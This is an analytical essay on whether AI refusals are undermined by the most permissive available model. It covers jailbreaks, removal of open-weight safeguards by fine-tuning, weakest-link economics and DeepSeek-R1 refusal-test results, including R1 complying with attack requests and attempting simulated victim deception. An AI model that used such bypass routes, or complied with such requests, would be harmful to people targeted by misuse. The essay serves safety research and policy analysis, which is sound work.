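# Do AI Refusals Protect Only as Well as the Most Permissive Developer?

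## What refusals are and why the most permissive developer matters

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. A model refuses when it declines a request because its training or its operator's rules treat the request as harmful. For example, a model that explains how vaccines work will usually refuse to explain how to make a virus spread faster. The companies that build the most capable models count on refusals, along with several other safeguards, to keep people from using those models for biological attacks, large cyberattacks and other mass harm.

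The hope rests on a view of who commits such attacks. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Claude's developer, Anthropic, argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. Someone who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline. A capable model could break that pattern by coaching a beginner through a difficult process over weeks or months, which a search engine does not do. If every capable model withholds that coaching, the would-be attacker stays roughly as dangerous as before. Developers have acted on this reasoning. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they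 released in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

The objection is that an attacker needs only one comparable model that does not refuse, so how firmly the others refuse does not affect the outcome.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gave an early version of this argument, starting from falling costs. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 an estimated 29 organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3 used. As the number of developers grows, their decisions about safeguards vary more. Some will leave safeguards out, for instance because they can make a product worse. The French company Mistral had already released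 some models without them so that users could work out their own moderation. Even if some countries make safeguards compulsory, Bernardi and colleagues expect more permissive countries to remain.

Amodei concedes much of this. In the same essay, he says that not every company runs Anthropic's extra filters against biological weapons, that nothing requires a company to keep them, and that firms could end up in a "prisoner's dilemma" in which each saves money by dropping them.

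The floor is the most capable help with a given kind of harm that a user with a given amount of money and patience can get from any available model. A strict developer's safeguards withhold only the help above that floor. The dispute is about how much help that is, which could make refusals anything from useless to a bit weaker than they look.

### How developers train refusals, and what they add around them

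A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, which may well include virology papers and security manuals. This stage does not teach it to refuse requests. Developers add refusals later, in post-training. They show the model examples of good answers or score its answers against written rules, and adjust its parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that determine its output) until it reliably turns down certain requests. Anthropic's rules for Claude are mostly broad principles, but they include a few absolute prohibitions, one of them on helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions a second method, suppressing the dangerous capability itself so that the model could not answer even if it did not refuse.

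A model trained to refuse a request generally still has the knowledge to answer it, so a cleverly written prompt, called a jailbreak, can sometimes draw that knowledge out. Amodei says all models can be jailbroken, which is why hosted services add filters, monitoring and account checks around the model. These are system-level safeguards, whereas trained refusals are a model-level safeguard.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how the layers fit together at a hypothetical developer. New users must prove their identity before getting an account. A classifier, a smaller program trained to recognise harmful material, checks each request and rejects harmful ones. If a request gets through and the model answers, another classifier checks the request and answer together and can block the reply. Both classifiers keep a log. A user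 who keeps triggering them is suspended, then warned, then banned, and in egregious cases a human reviewer reports them to the authorities. The developer also pays outsiders for jailbreaks, even buying them on black markets when the price falls low enough for an amateur to afford, and retrains the model and the classifiers against them every 24 hours. Probably few real companies do all of this. The safeguards also cost money, and Amodei puts Anthropic's biological-weapon classifiers at close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models.

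Clymer and colleagues measure how much these layers slow misuse, not whether they make it impossible. They estimate how many hours a person must spend evading the safeguards to get a given number of harmful requests answered, and compare that with the time a novice would be willing to spend. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

Suppose a novice needs three months to jailbreak the strictest model, but only a weekend to get an equally capable permissive model working. Even if the strict developer doubles its safeguards, the novice can still get help in a weekend.

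### Hosted models and downloadable weights

How long a permissive model stays available depends on how people reach it. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users send it text through a website or programming interface without receiving the weights. When the provider improves a filter, the change applies to every user at once, and the provider can also cut off individual accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from cyberattacks and fraud to biological misuse. In each case Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. These bans don't block access to other companies' models. In some cases Anthropic also passed intelligence to the authorities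 and industry partners, which helps a little with that problem.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The download includes the model's trained refusals but not the developer's classifiers, logs and identity checks. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples, can remove the refusals with very little computing power, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) acknowledges while arguing against restrictions on such models. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes numerous open-weight models that users have retrained to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks. It also mentions a more durable method, filtering dangerous subjects out of the training text so that the model never learns them, but judges the techniques for protecting open-weight models immature overall.

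The developer also can't take the file back. It can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one will keep it. Anthropic made this point in a July 2026 statement on open weights, in which it also opposed banning them and called for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Keeping a model hosted lowers this risk but doesn't remove it, since weights can leak. Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request.

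A recent case is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) announced in August 2026. Z.ai at first limited access to selected security partners in controlled environments, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After two weeks of safety evaluation, it released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter account, calls these guardrails temporary and contrasts them with the standing registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most cyber-capable models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, concluded that the model came without meaningful safeguards against misuse. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a competing product, though it did publish test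 results to support it. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai, by contrast, argues that small security teams and open-source programmers should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed providers should not control them.

### Four conditions

The objection succeeds only if four things are true together, for the same user and the same harm.

1. **A permissive model exists.** Some available model answers the request, either as released or after a cheap modification.
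2. **It is capable enough for the harm.**
3. **The user can find it and run it.**
4. **Switching to it costs little**, in money, time, quality of help and risk of getting caught.

Researchers use refusal tests to find out whether a permissive model exists. They send a model a set of harmful requests and count the share it answers. The best-known example is the testing of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. Laws and international agreements try to prevent permissive models from existing. The problem can get worse even without a new developer, if a strict developer relaxes its release rules after a rival has released a similar model.

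Refusal tests reveal little about capability. A model that answers everything but gets the chemistry wrong is not much of a threat, so the useful evaluations measure safeguards and dangerous skills in the same models. If an attack takes a fixed level of skill, a permissive model need only reach that level, not match the best models, and refusals by better models delay the attack only until it does. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, reported in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed the closed ones by a matter of months in cyber skills, and that the gap had narrowed.

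A delay of months can still be useful. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can build sophisticated cyber exploits on its own, only to trusted defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. By September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had strong capabilities of the same kind. A head start would probably be less useful in biology, where Amodei expects defence to be much slower than attack.

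People probably differ most in their ability to find and run a model. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop, so a user has to rent suitable machines or find a company that serves the model without filters. A programmer can do this easily, but it may be a real obstacle for the unskilled loner whom refusals are supposed to stop. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) includes this difference in a mathematical model of open release. Even safeguards that experts can remove may deter some opportunistic users, and they are worth including if the misuse they deter outweighs the trouble they cause defenders and the benefits they forgo. Estimating how many users they deter requires records of what people do after a refusal.

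Those records are also evidence about how hard it is to switch models, as is experience in other trades where a customer turned away by one firm can go to another. People routinely switch between models for harmless work, but someone planning an attack may distrust an unfamiliar service or give up after a refusal.

Amodei raises a doubt about the threat, suggesting that most disturbed individuals may lack the patience to make a weapon when the process takes months even with an AI guiding them. If so, refusals should work better on them, since a person who won't persist with the weapon may not persist in searching for a permissive model either. Organised terrorists will put in the time, so the objection that refusals protect only as well as the most permissive developer looks much stronger in their case.

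### The developers in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest publicly available models, the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. All three offer their best models only as hosted services, as does xAI with Grok. In October, closed models held the top eight places on one widely used capability ranking, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

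The leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, mainly DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). The lead among them changes quickly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. Z.ai announced its successor within two months. American companies also release open weights, and Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, saw Western open models recovering ground in October.

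Companies can't be sorted simply into strict and permissive ones. An open-weight model can, as released, refuse more than a hosted one. The most permissive source may not be a developer, since anyone with the hardware can serve a retrained copy of someone else's model. A single company can also apply different rules to its hosted service and its downloadable models. DeepSeek offers both, and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that under a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December, approval for the hosted service no longer automatically covers release of the weights.

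## Theory: when one permissive developer undoes the others' refusals

A small formal model shows when the objection holds. Take one risk domain, meaning one kind of harm, such as cyberattack. Developer i's model has capability C_i in that domain, and s_i is what an attacker must spend to get its help, for instance by finding a jailbreak or by renting machines and retraining a downloaded copy. An attacker with budget b uses the most capable model they can afford to unlock, so the floor is

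F(b) = the largest C_i among developers with s_i ≤ b.

The protected margin is the largest C_i of all, minus F(b).

Suppose there are three developers. Alpha's model has a capability of 90 and costs $10,000 to unlock. Beta's has a capability of 80 and costs $100 to unlock. Gamma's has a capability of 70 and helps anyone for free. An attacker with $50 can use only Gamma's model, so the floor is 70 and the margin is 20. An attacker with $500 can also afford to unlock Beta's, so the floor is 80 and the margin is 10. The table shows how each attacker's floor changes when a developer changes something.

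| Change | Floor with $50 | Floor with $500 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 70 | 80 |
| Alpha's cost rises to $100,000 | 70 | 80 |
| Beta's cost rises to $1,000 | 70 | 70 |
| Gamma's cost rises to $1,000 | no help | 80 |
| Beta's and Gamma's costs both rise to $1,000 | no help | no help |
| Alpha's cost falls to $400 | 70 | 90 |
| Gamma's capability rises to 85 | 85 | 85 |

Alpha can make its model ten times harder to unlock without changing anything for either attacker, which is the objection in its simplest form. But even as the strictest developer, Alpha can still make things worse by getting careless, because the richer attacker gains ten points if the cost of unlocking its model falls to $400.

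The most permissive developer doesn't always determine how much protection refusals provide, either. Gamma is the most permissive of the three, but the attacker with $500 ignores it because they can afford Beta's better model. Protection depends on which developer offers the most capable model within an attacker's budget, and that may be a different company for a teenager than for an organised group.

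### Harms that take a fixed level of skill

If an attack requires a fixed level of skill, T, refusals matter only while the floor is below T and the best model is at or above T.

Whether Alpha's refusals protect against the attacker with $500 depends on T, which varies by attack. If T is 95, no model is good enough, so Alpha's refusals prevent nothing yet. If T is 75, Beta's model is good enough, so Alpha's refusals no longer prevent anything. If T is 85, only Alpha's model is good enough, so its refusals are the only thing preventing the harm.

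Capabilities also rise over time, so Alpha's lead over Beta only delays attackers. If every model gains two points a month, Beta reaches Alpha's present level in five months, and the attacker with $500 can then use Beta's model for anything that requires Alpha's today. In cyber skills, UK AISI put the real lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

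Defenders have to use the delay for it to be worth anything. The same paper derives the chance that they do, for a developer that gives selected defenders early access and releases the model to everyone τ years later. Say defenders finish deploying their protection at an average rate of μ per year, and attackers find a substitute at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that the defenders finish before the attackers find a substitute, and before the public release, is

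μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In the paper's illustrative baseline, defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year, and a one-year head start works roughly 70% of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, the chance is 11%, and a longer head start barely helps because the attackers have usually found a substitute long before it ends. The value of a head start therefore depends on how fast the defence is as well as on how long the head start lasts.

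### Protection as a weakest-link good

For a harm that takes skill T, an attacker pays the lowest s_i among the developers whose models are good enough. In the example, a harm that takes skill 75 costs $100 and one that takes skill 85 costs $10,000. Economists were studying protection that depends on a minimum long before language models existed.

The theory begins with Hirshleifer (1983), *From weakest-link to best-shot*, which is about public goods. These are things such as flood defences that benefit everyone, including people who didn't contribute to them. Hirshleifer pointed out that a community sometimes gets only the smallest of its members' contributions, as when each person looks after one link of a chain, and sometimes only the largest. Economists had usually assumed that it gets the sum. A correction to the paper, Hirshleifer (1985), writes the weakest-link case as X = min x_i,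 where x_i is what person i contributes and X is what everyone gets. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian gives the example of a city wall of uneven height. Attackers come over at the lowest point, so adding stone anywhere else doesn't make the city safer.

Varian also works out how much each contributor would rationally put in. Suppose Alpha, Beta and Gamma now have equally capable models, and the same spending on safeguards buys each of them the same protection. If the others matched its spending, Alpha would be willing to spend up to $50 million a year, Beta $20 million and Gamma $5 million. Each developer matches the lowest spender, up to its own limit, because spending more buys no extra protection and spending less lowers the protection for everyone, including itself.

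Any common level of spending from zero to $5 million is therefore stable. No one gains by cutting if everyone expects $5 million, or by spending alone if everyone expects nothing, although all three would be better off at $5 million. The level such a group reaches depends largely on what its members expect of each other. It can't exceed what the least willing member will pay, so Alpha's $50 million doesn't affect the outcome.

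In ordinary free-riding, contributions add up, so a dollar from Alpha does as much good as a dollar from Gamma, and each developer would rather let somebody else spend it. Varian shows that in a simple version of this game, the developer with the most to gain per dollar pays for everything and the rest pay nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, a developer can't leave the job to others, because its own shortfall lets the attackers in. Hirshleifer accordingly found that underprovision is milder under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed this prediction in experiments.

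Their subjects moved in sequence, however, which makes the good outcome easier to reach. Varian finds that when players move one after another and can see earlier choices, only the highest of the stable levels remains. The first mover knows that the others will match it, up to the highest level the least willing player will accept. This is an argument for developers to publish which safeguards they run, since a developer that has to guess at its rivals' safeguards may well guess low.

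The harder problem is a developer whose limit is close to zero. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* observes that open release can win a company users, undercut a competitor's product or establish a technical standard, while third parties are harmed by misuse. If Gamma is in that position, the highest stable level for all three developers is also close to zero. Mutual reassurance won't raise it, so somebody has to pay Gamma or compel it. Amodei's "prisoner's dilemma" is similar because each firm saves money by dropping its filters even when every other firm keeps them. In a true weakest-link game, a firm drops its filters only because it expects another firm to do so, and a credible promise could be enough to prevent that.

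Varian finds that the number of developers makes no difference to reliability if they are identical. If their safeguard costs differ, reliability falls as developers are added, because each newcomer might be one for whom safeguards are unusually expensive. The worry that Bernardi and colleagues raised about falling training costs is therefore mostly about how much developers differ.

A group stuck at a low level might also escape if a few members move first. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) studies airline security and vaccination, where one party's precautions affect everyone else's risk. It gives conditions under which a coalition can tip the whole group from a bad equilibrium to a good one, and shows that the smallest such coalition is also the cheapest. But a strict weakest link is hard to tip, because if only two of ten developers start spending, the minimum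 stays at zero and the other eight have no reason to follow. Unless the developers can watch and anticipate one another, nine must move before the tenth gains anything by joining.

### The unilateralist's curse

So far, the permissive developer has been one that cares less about the harm or finds safeguards more expensive. The same problem can arise among developers who all want the best for everyone, because they won't all judge a release the same way.

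Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates the step's value, with random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A harmful step is therefore taken if even one member overestimates its value badly enough, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic member, however sensible the group is on average. If each of N members has an independent probability p of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

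If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of a permissive release that turns out to be harmful, the chance of at least one such release is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. With twenty developers it is 64%. To get the risk for ten developers back down to 5%, each would have to cut its own chance to about half a percent, which requires much better judgement than any of them would need alone. Bostrom and colleagues use a different example, in which the harm is as large as the typical error in judging it. One person gets that wrong about 16% of the time, but in a group of four, the chance that at least one person does is about 50%.

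The unilateralist's curse can apply to reversible steps, but it is more severe for irreversible ones. Releasing a model's weights is nearly a pure example of an irreversible step, and Microsoft (2026) concedes the loss of control even in a letter that opposes prohibiting open weights.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. The group can pool its information, vote or defer to an institution. Members who can't communicate can still correct for the curse by imagining that their own estimate is the highest in the group and asking what the others have noticed. In one of the paper's calculations, each member of a group of two should go ahead only if they expect a benefit of at least about half a standard deviation, and in a group of four the threshold is a full standard deviation. On this view, a developer about to release weights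 while nine comparable firms hold theirs back would treat the other firms' decisions as evidence against releasing. National law solves the problem only within a country. Between countries, the governments are the members of the group, and the one with the most favorable view of the release is the most likely to allow it.

The 40% figure depends on assumptions that fit AI developers only loosely. Companies read the same safety research and watch each other's launches, so their errors are not independent. One firm's release also affects the next firm's decision, especially if the next firm's safety policy lets it take rivals' models into account. Permissive releases are also often deliberate. Several companies publish weights as a business strategy, and their probability of a permissive release is near 100%. The formula is more informative about the next dangerous capability, since perhaps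 only a handful of developers will have it at first and some of them may hesitate to release it.

The curse assumes that such releases are harmful, but this is also disputed. Microsoft says in its letter that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, goes further and argues that acting without society's consent has mostly worked out well. It relies on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Their own example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong. But they suggest that the successes may be better remembered than the failures, and that some extra unilateralism could have been a useful correction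 in more deferential times.

The history of mavericks seems a weak guide to these releases. The average unilateral act in that history did some good, but the fear about a model that can coach someone through making a weapon is about one very bad case. One would expect a long run of harmless releases at first whether or not that fear is justified.

### Two opposite conclusions from the same premise

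People who agree that the weakest available model matters most have drawn nearly opposite lessons from it.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, concludes that every developer should meet a common standard. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reasons that attackers refused by one model will probably try others until they give up, get caught or find one weak enough to break. FAR.AI therefore published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any leading model should withstand. The list includes only attacks that other developers' defences already stop, so a company that fails can't claim that the task is impossible.

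In the model, this is the right place to apply pressure, because Beta and Gamma, unlike Alpha, can lower the floor. Varian's analysis gives another reason to favor a public standard. If a court holds developers to a stated level of care and makes those that fall short pay for the resulting losses, meeting the standard becomes a stable outcome, and making the standard public helps each developer expect the others to meet it. Making developers pay regardless of how much care they took does not generally work in a weakest-link setting, because a party that expects full compensation has little reason to be careful itself.

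But the standard has to cover every developer whose model is capable enough to help cause the harm. If nine out of ten comply, the attacker can use the tenth's model. Developers also have to be able to meet the standard, and open weights make that difficult. The four models that FAR.AI tested are all hosted, so their developers can quickly add filters and monitoring. If Gamma's model can be downloaded, a filter won't raise the attacker's cost to $1,000. Gamma would have to make the model worse at the dangerous task or not release the weights.

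In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) choose the second course for the most dangerous models. They propose an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. For hosted models, they recommend checking who customers are, so that scientists with a good reason can keep their access and the provider can cut off anyone who abuses it. Their line is a capability threshold like T, and the agreement would have to be in place before the first open-weight model crosses it.

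In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026), Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable capabilities. He also objects to leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that American rules penalising open weights would give other countries the lead in open-weight models.

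In this model, as Stoica argues, extra restrictions on a developer like Alpha leave the floor unchanged. But the argument depends on what counts as "comparable". A freely available model at 80 makes Alpha's refusals pointless for harms that require 75, but not for harms that require 85. Nor does the argument show that Alpha could safely stop refusing, because everyone's floor would then rise to 90.

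The argument also assumes that the American developers are the strict ones. In FAR.AI's tests, the two models whose safeguards could be broken for under $300 were xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An American rule that made those two harder to break would reduce the capability available to some attackers, at least down to the level of the best open-weight model.

How much a restriction achieves depends mainly on the attacker, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* quantifies this. If an attacker would find a substitute at rate λ anyway, then after t years an open release adds only a fraction e^(−λt) of the model's usefulness to what they could expect to have without it. The paper again assumes that a resourceful attacker needs about a year on average to find a substitute, which makes the fraction 39% after one year. For an opportunist with no other way to get such a model, it is close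 to 100%. Restriction therefore protects far less against a state or an organised gang than against an unskilled loner.

The same measure applies to defenders. The paper assumes that ordinary defenders take about 17 months on average to find a substitute, so a release adds 50% for them after a year, more than it adds for the resourceful attacker. This is the best argument for open release, stronger than the claim that restriction is futile. It would fail if the model were much more useful to attackers than to defenders. If it were five times as useful to attackers, they would gain more from the release than defenders, even where they found substitutes much faster.

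FAR.AI and Stoica do not really contradict each other. FAR.AI describes what would work if every relevant developer could be brought in, and Stoica expects that some can't. FAR.AI's conclusion looks right when the most permissive model is a hosted service with poor filters, because its owner can fix them in weeks. When the most permissive model can be downloaded, Stoica's conclusion is hard to avoid for any harm the model can already support.

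### Where the model is too simple

The attacker in the theoretical model knows every C_i and s_i, but real attackers don't. A beginner may be unable to tell a permissive AI model that gets the chemistry right from one that makes it up, and some attackers will stay with a service they already use. Suppose that seven attackers in ten find the easiest AI model that is good enough and the other three try only their usual one. Better safeguards at a strict developer would then still stop some of those three.

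Economists call this a weaker link. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, applies the idea to countries keeping out foreign pests, where effort above the lowest level still helps, but by a shrinking amount. Hirshleifer's correction has a formula for the cases in between, which gives full weight to the smallest contribution and smaller weights to the larger ones. Those smaller weights approach zero as attackers' knowledge of the market becomes more complete. AI models are easy to look up and compare, so the smaller weights are probably close to zero for a determined attacker.

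A dollar figure also leaves out much of what an attacker needs. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips to run its downloadable Kimi K3 model. An attacker who can pay for the hardware may still lack the skill or patience to use it.

A model's capability can also vary across tasks within a risk domain. A permissive model may be as good as the leader at finding software flaws but much worse at carrying out an intrusion without help. Someone who switches to it gets a substitute for only part of the job, and an attack that needs every part to succeed can fail where the model is weak.

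The model also leaves out the risk of getting caught. If each failed attempt at a strict provider carried a 10% chance of a report to the police, an attacker who tried three strict services before reaching a permissive one would have a 27% chance of being reported, even though the most permissive service was as permissive as before. An attacker who goes straight to a downloaded model avoids this risk, so it falls mainly on attackers who are impulsive or badly informed.

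Other omissions make refusals look stronger than they are. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, says much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which lets it run code and use files without supervision. Improving that software can raise the floor even if no developer releases a new model. Attackers can also split a task between models, so the floor for the whole task may be higher than the capability of any one model they can unlock.

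## Refusal tests of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. It came close to the best models of the time. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, it scored 79.8% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, and 71.5% on a set of doctoral-level science questions, against o1's 75.7%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in *Questions for the Record* (2025), his written answers to a committee of the US Congress, that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead over Chinese developers from 18 months to six.

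R1 also quickly gained a reputation for answering anything. On 31 January, researchers at Cisco, an American networking and security company, and the University of Pennsylvania reported that they had got it to comply with all 50 harmful requests they tried (Fortune, 2025). More tests followed from universities, Anthropic and eventually the US government, and R1 became the standard example of a permissive model. Earlier open-weight models had weak refusals too, but R1 was much closer to the best closed models in capability. Newer models have since replaced every model in these tests, but Pelrine found in *Security Stress Test* that the safeguards of the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro were just as weak.

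### Tests with jailbreaks

Cisco's team drew the 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests that researchers use to compare results across models. HarmBench covers seven categories, including cybercrime and misinformation. The team used a program to search for a jailbreak for each request. Software then checked whether R1 had refused, and people verified the successful jailbreaks. The whole test cost less than $50. In the same kind of test, jailbreaks succeeded about a quarter of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview and 96% of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1, according to Gizmodo.

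The 100% is the share of requests for which the program found a working jailbreak. It doesn't mean that R1 would have answered all 50 if simply asked. The sample is also small. Llama's 96% is 48 out of 50, and a difference of two requests could easily be chance. Even if R1's true jailbreak rate were 94%, it would fail all 50 about one time in 20. The gap between R1 and o1-preview is far too large to be chance.

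Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safety. The test is weak evidence for that, because it didn't compare training methods, and Llama 3.1, which didn't have R1's reasoning training, did almost as badly. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of the model, gives the simpler explanation that R1 never had much safety training.

The US government's test came eight months later, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. CAISI sent overtly malicious requests, together with a common jailbreak, to three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The most secure DeepSeek model, a May 2025 update called R1-0528, complied with 94% of the requests, against 8% for the American models. The American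 models included the open-weight gpt-oss, so a developer can apparently train fairly firm refusals into a model whose weights it releases. Users who run such a model themselves can still get around its refusals, as CAISI noted in its later assessment of GLM-5.2.

Academic tests gave less lopsided results. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 810 jailbreak prompts, with GPT-4o judging the answers. The jailbreaks worked on R1 74% of the time, less often than on the other three open-weight models, which included Llama 3.3 (82%) and DeepSeek's own V3 (85%). They worked 57% of the time on OpenAI's o3-mini, the only closed model.

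*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested R1-0528, the same version that CAISI tested, on 96 jailbreak prompts. 40% succeeded, compared with 94% in CAISI's test. The two tests used different requests and different jailbreaks, and FlagEval graded the answers with StrongREJECT, a scoring method designed to give no credit for answers that comply without giving useful help. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap, because a compliance rate under jailbreak depends as much on the attack and the grading as on the model.

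### Tests without a dedicated jailbreak

The lowest well-known rate of unsafe answers for R1 is 12%, from Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*. They used ASTRAL, their own tool for generating harmful requests. It wrote three requests for each combination of 14 subjects (from animal abuse to terrorism), six writing styles and five kinds of persuasion, for a total of 1,260. GPT-3.5 graded the answers, and the researchers reviewed every one it marked unsafe or couldn't classify. They confirmed 151 unsafe answers from R1 (12.0%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2%). They didn't recheck the answers GPT-3.5 marked safe, so both counts may be too low.

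The model they called R1 was a smaller version with 70 billion parameters, because the full R1, with 671 billion, was too large for their computer. DeepSeek made the smaller version by training Meta's Llama 3.3 further on a large set of worked examples. This process, called distillation, passes on some of a large model's skill to a small one, but it can also weaken the small model's refusals. On all four of the plain-request benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues ran, the distilled version was less safe than the Llama model it came from. Among the distilled versions tested in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), the 70-billion version was the weakest at handling questions that it should refuse, and a version less than half its size was generally the best.

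The comparison with o3-mini was uneven as well. A filter in OpenAI's programming interface blocked 565 of the 1,260 requests before they reached the model, whereas R1 ran on the researchers' own machine with no filter. Of the 695 requests that reached o3-mini, 2.2% got an unsafe answer. The test therefore favors OpenAI as a comparison of trained refusals, but it seems about right as a comparison of what an attacker would encounter, because a downloaded copy of R1 has no filter either.

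Zhou and colleagues tested the full R1 on plain requests and found much higher rates than 12%. On 5,694 requests that other researchers had built from government regulations and company policies, R1 gave unsafe answers to 48% and o3-mini to 30%. The difference was far larger on cybersecurity tests. When asked for help with 377 attack techniques, R1 complied 93% of the time and o3-mini 19%. In 200 simulated conversations, the tested model had to trick a victim, played by another model, into giving up information or running malware. R1 tried every time and o3-mini 5% of the time. An average over all subjects can therefore hide how rarely a model refuses in the risk domain that matters.

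R1's refusals were similarly uneven in Chinese. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a study from the telecoms company China Unicom, compared the full R1 with other Chinese models. It used CHiSafetyBench, a set of test questions based on a Chinese government safety standard. R1 refused 67.6% of the risky questions, while the best model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, refused 77.7%. R1 refused 94% of the questions in a category called "violation of values" but only 32% of those inviting discrimination. Its refusals therefore did work on at least some subjects that Chinese regulators care about. The test's refusal questions include little about weapons or cyberattacks.

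On biological weapons, the main evidence comes from Anthropic, which tests whether models will produce information about such weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. In February 2025, Amodei told the journalist Jordan Schneider on the ChinaTalk podcast that R1 did worse than basically any model the company had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information". Clark later reported that R1-0528 refused four of Anthropic's 24 expert-level questions about turning biological agents into weapons, all of which specialists had rated as concerning. Two Claude 4 models were stricter, refusing 13 and 12, but still answered about half of the questions.

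### The same model with and without a filter

DeepSeek published its own safety results in 2025 with the *Nature* version of its paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes that version as the first peer-reviewed study of the model. DeepSeek's results explain most of the spread in the other tests' results, because DeepSeek varied the request and the filter while keeping the model the same.

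DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades matched human graders' more than 95% of the time in a sample. DeepSeek then repeated the test with the questions randomly combined with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. It tested R1 both alone and with the filter on its hosted service. The filter flags suspicious conversations and has a second model, V3, decide whether to withdraw the answer.

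| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| R1, weights alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 behind DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |

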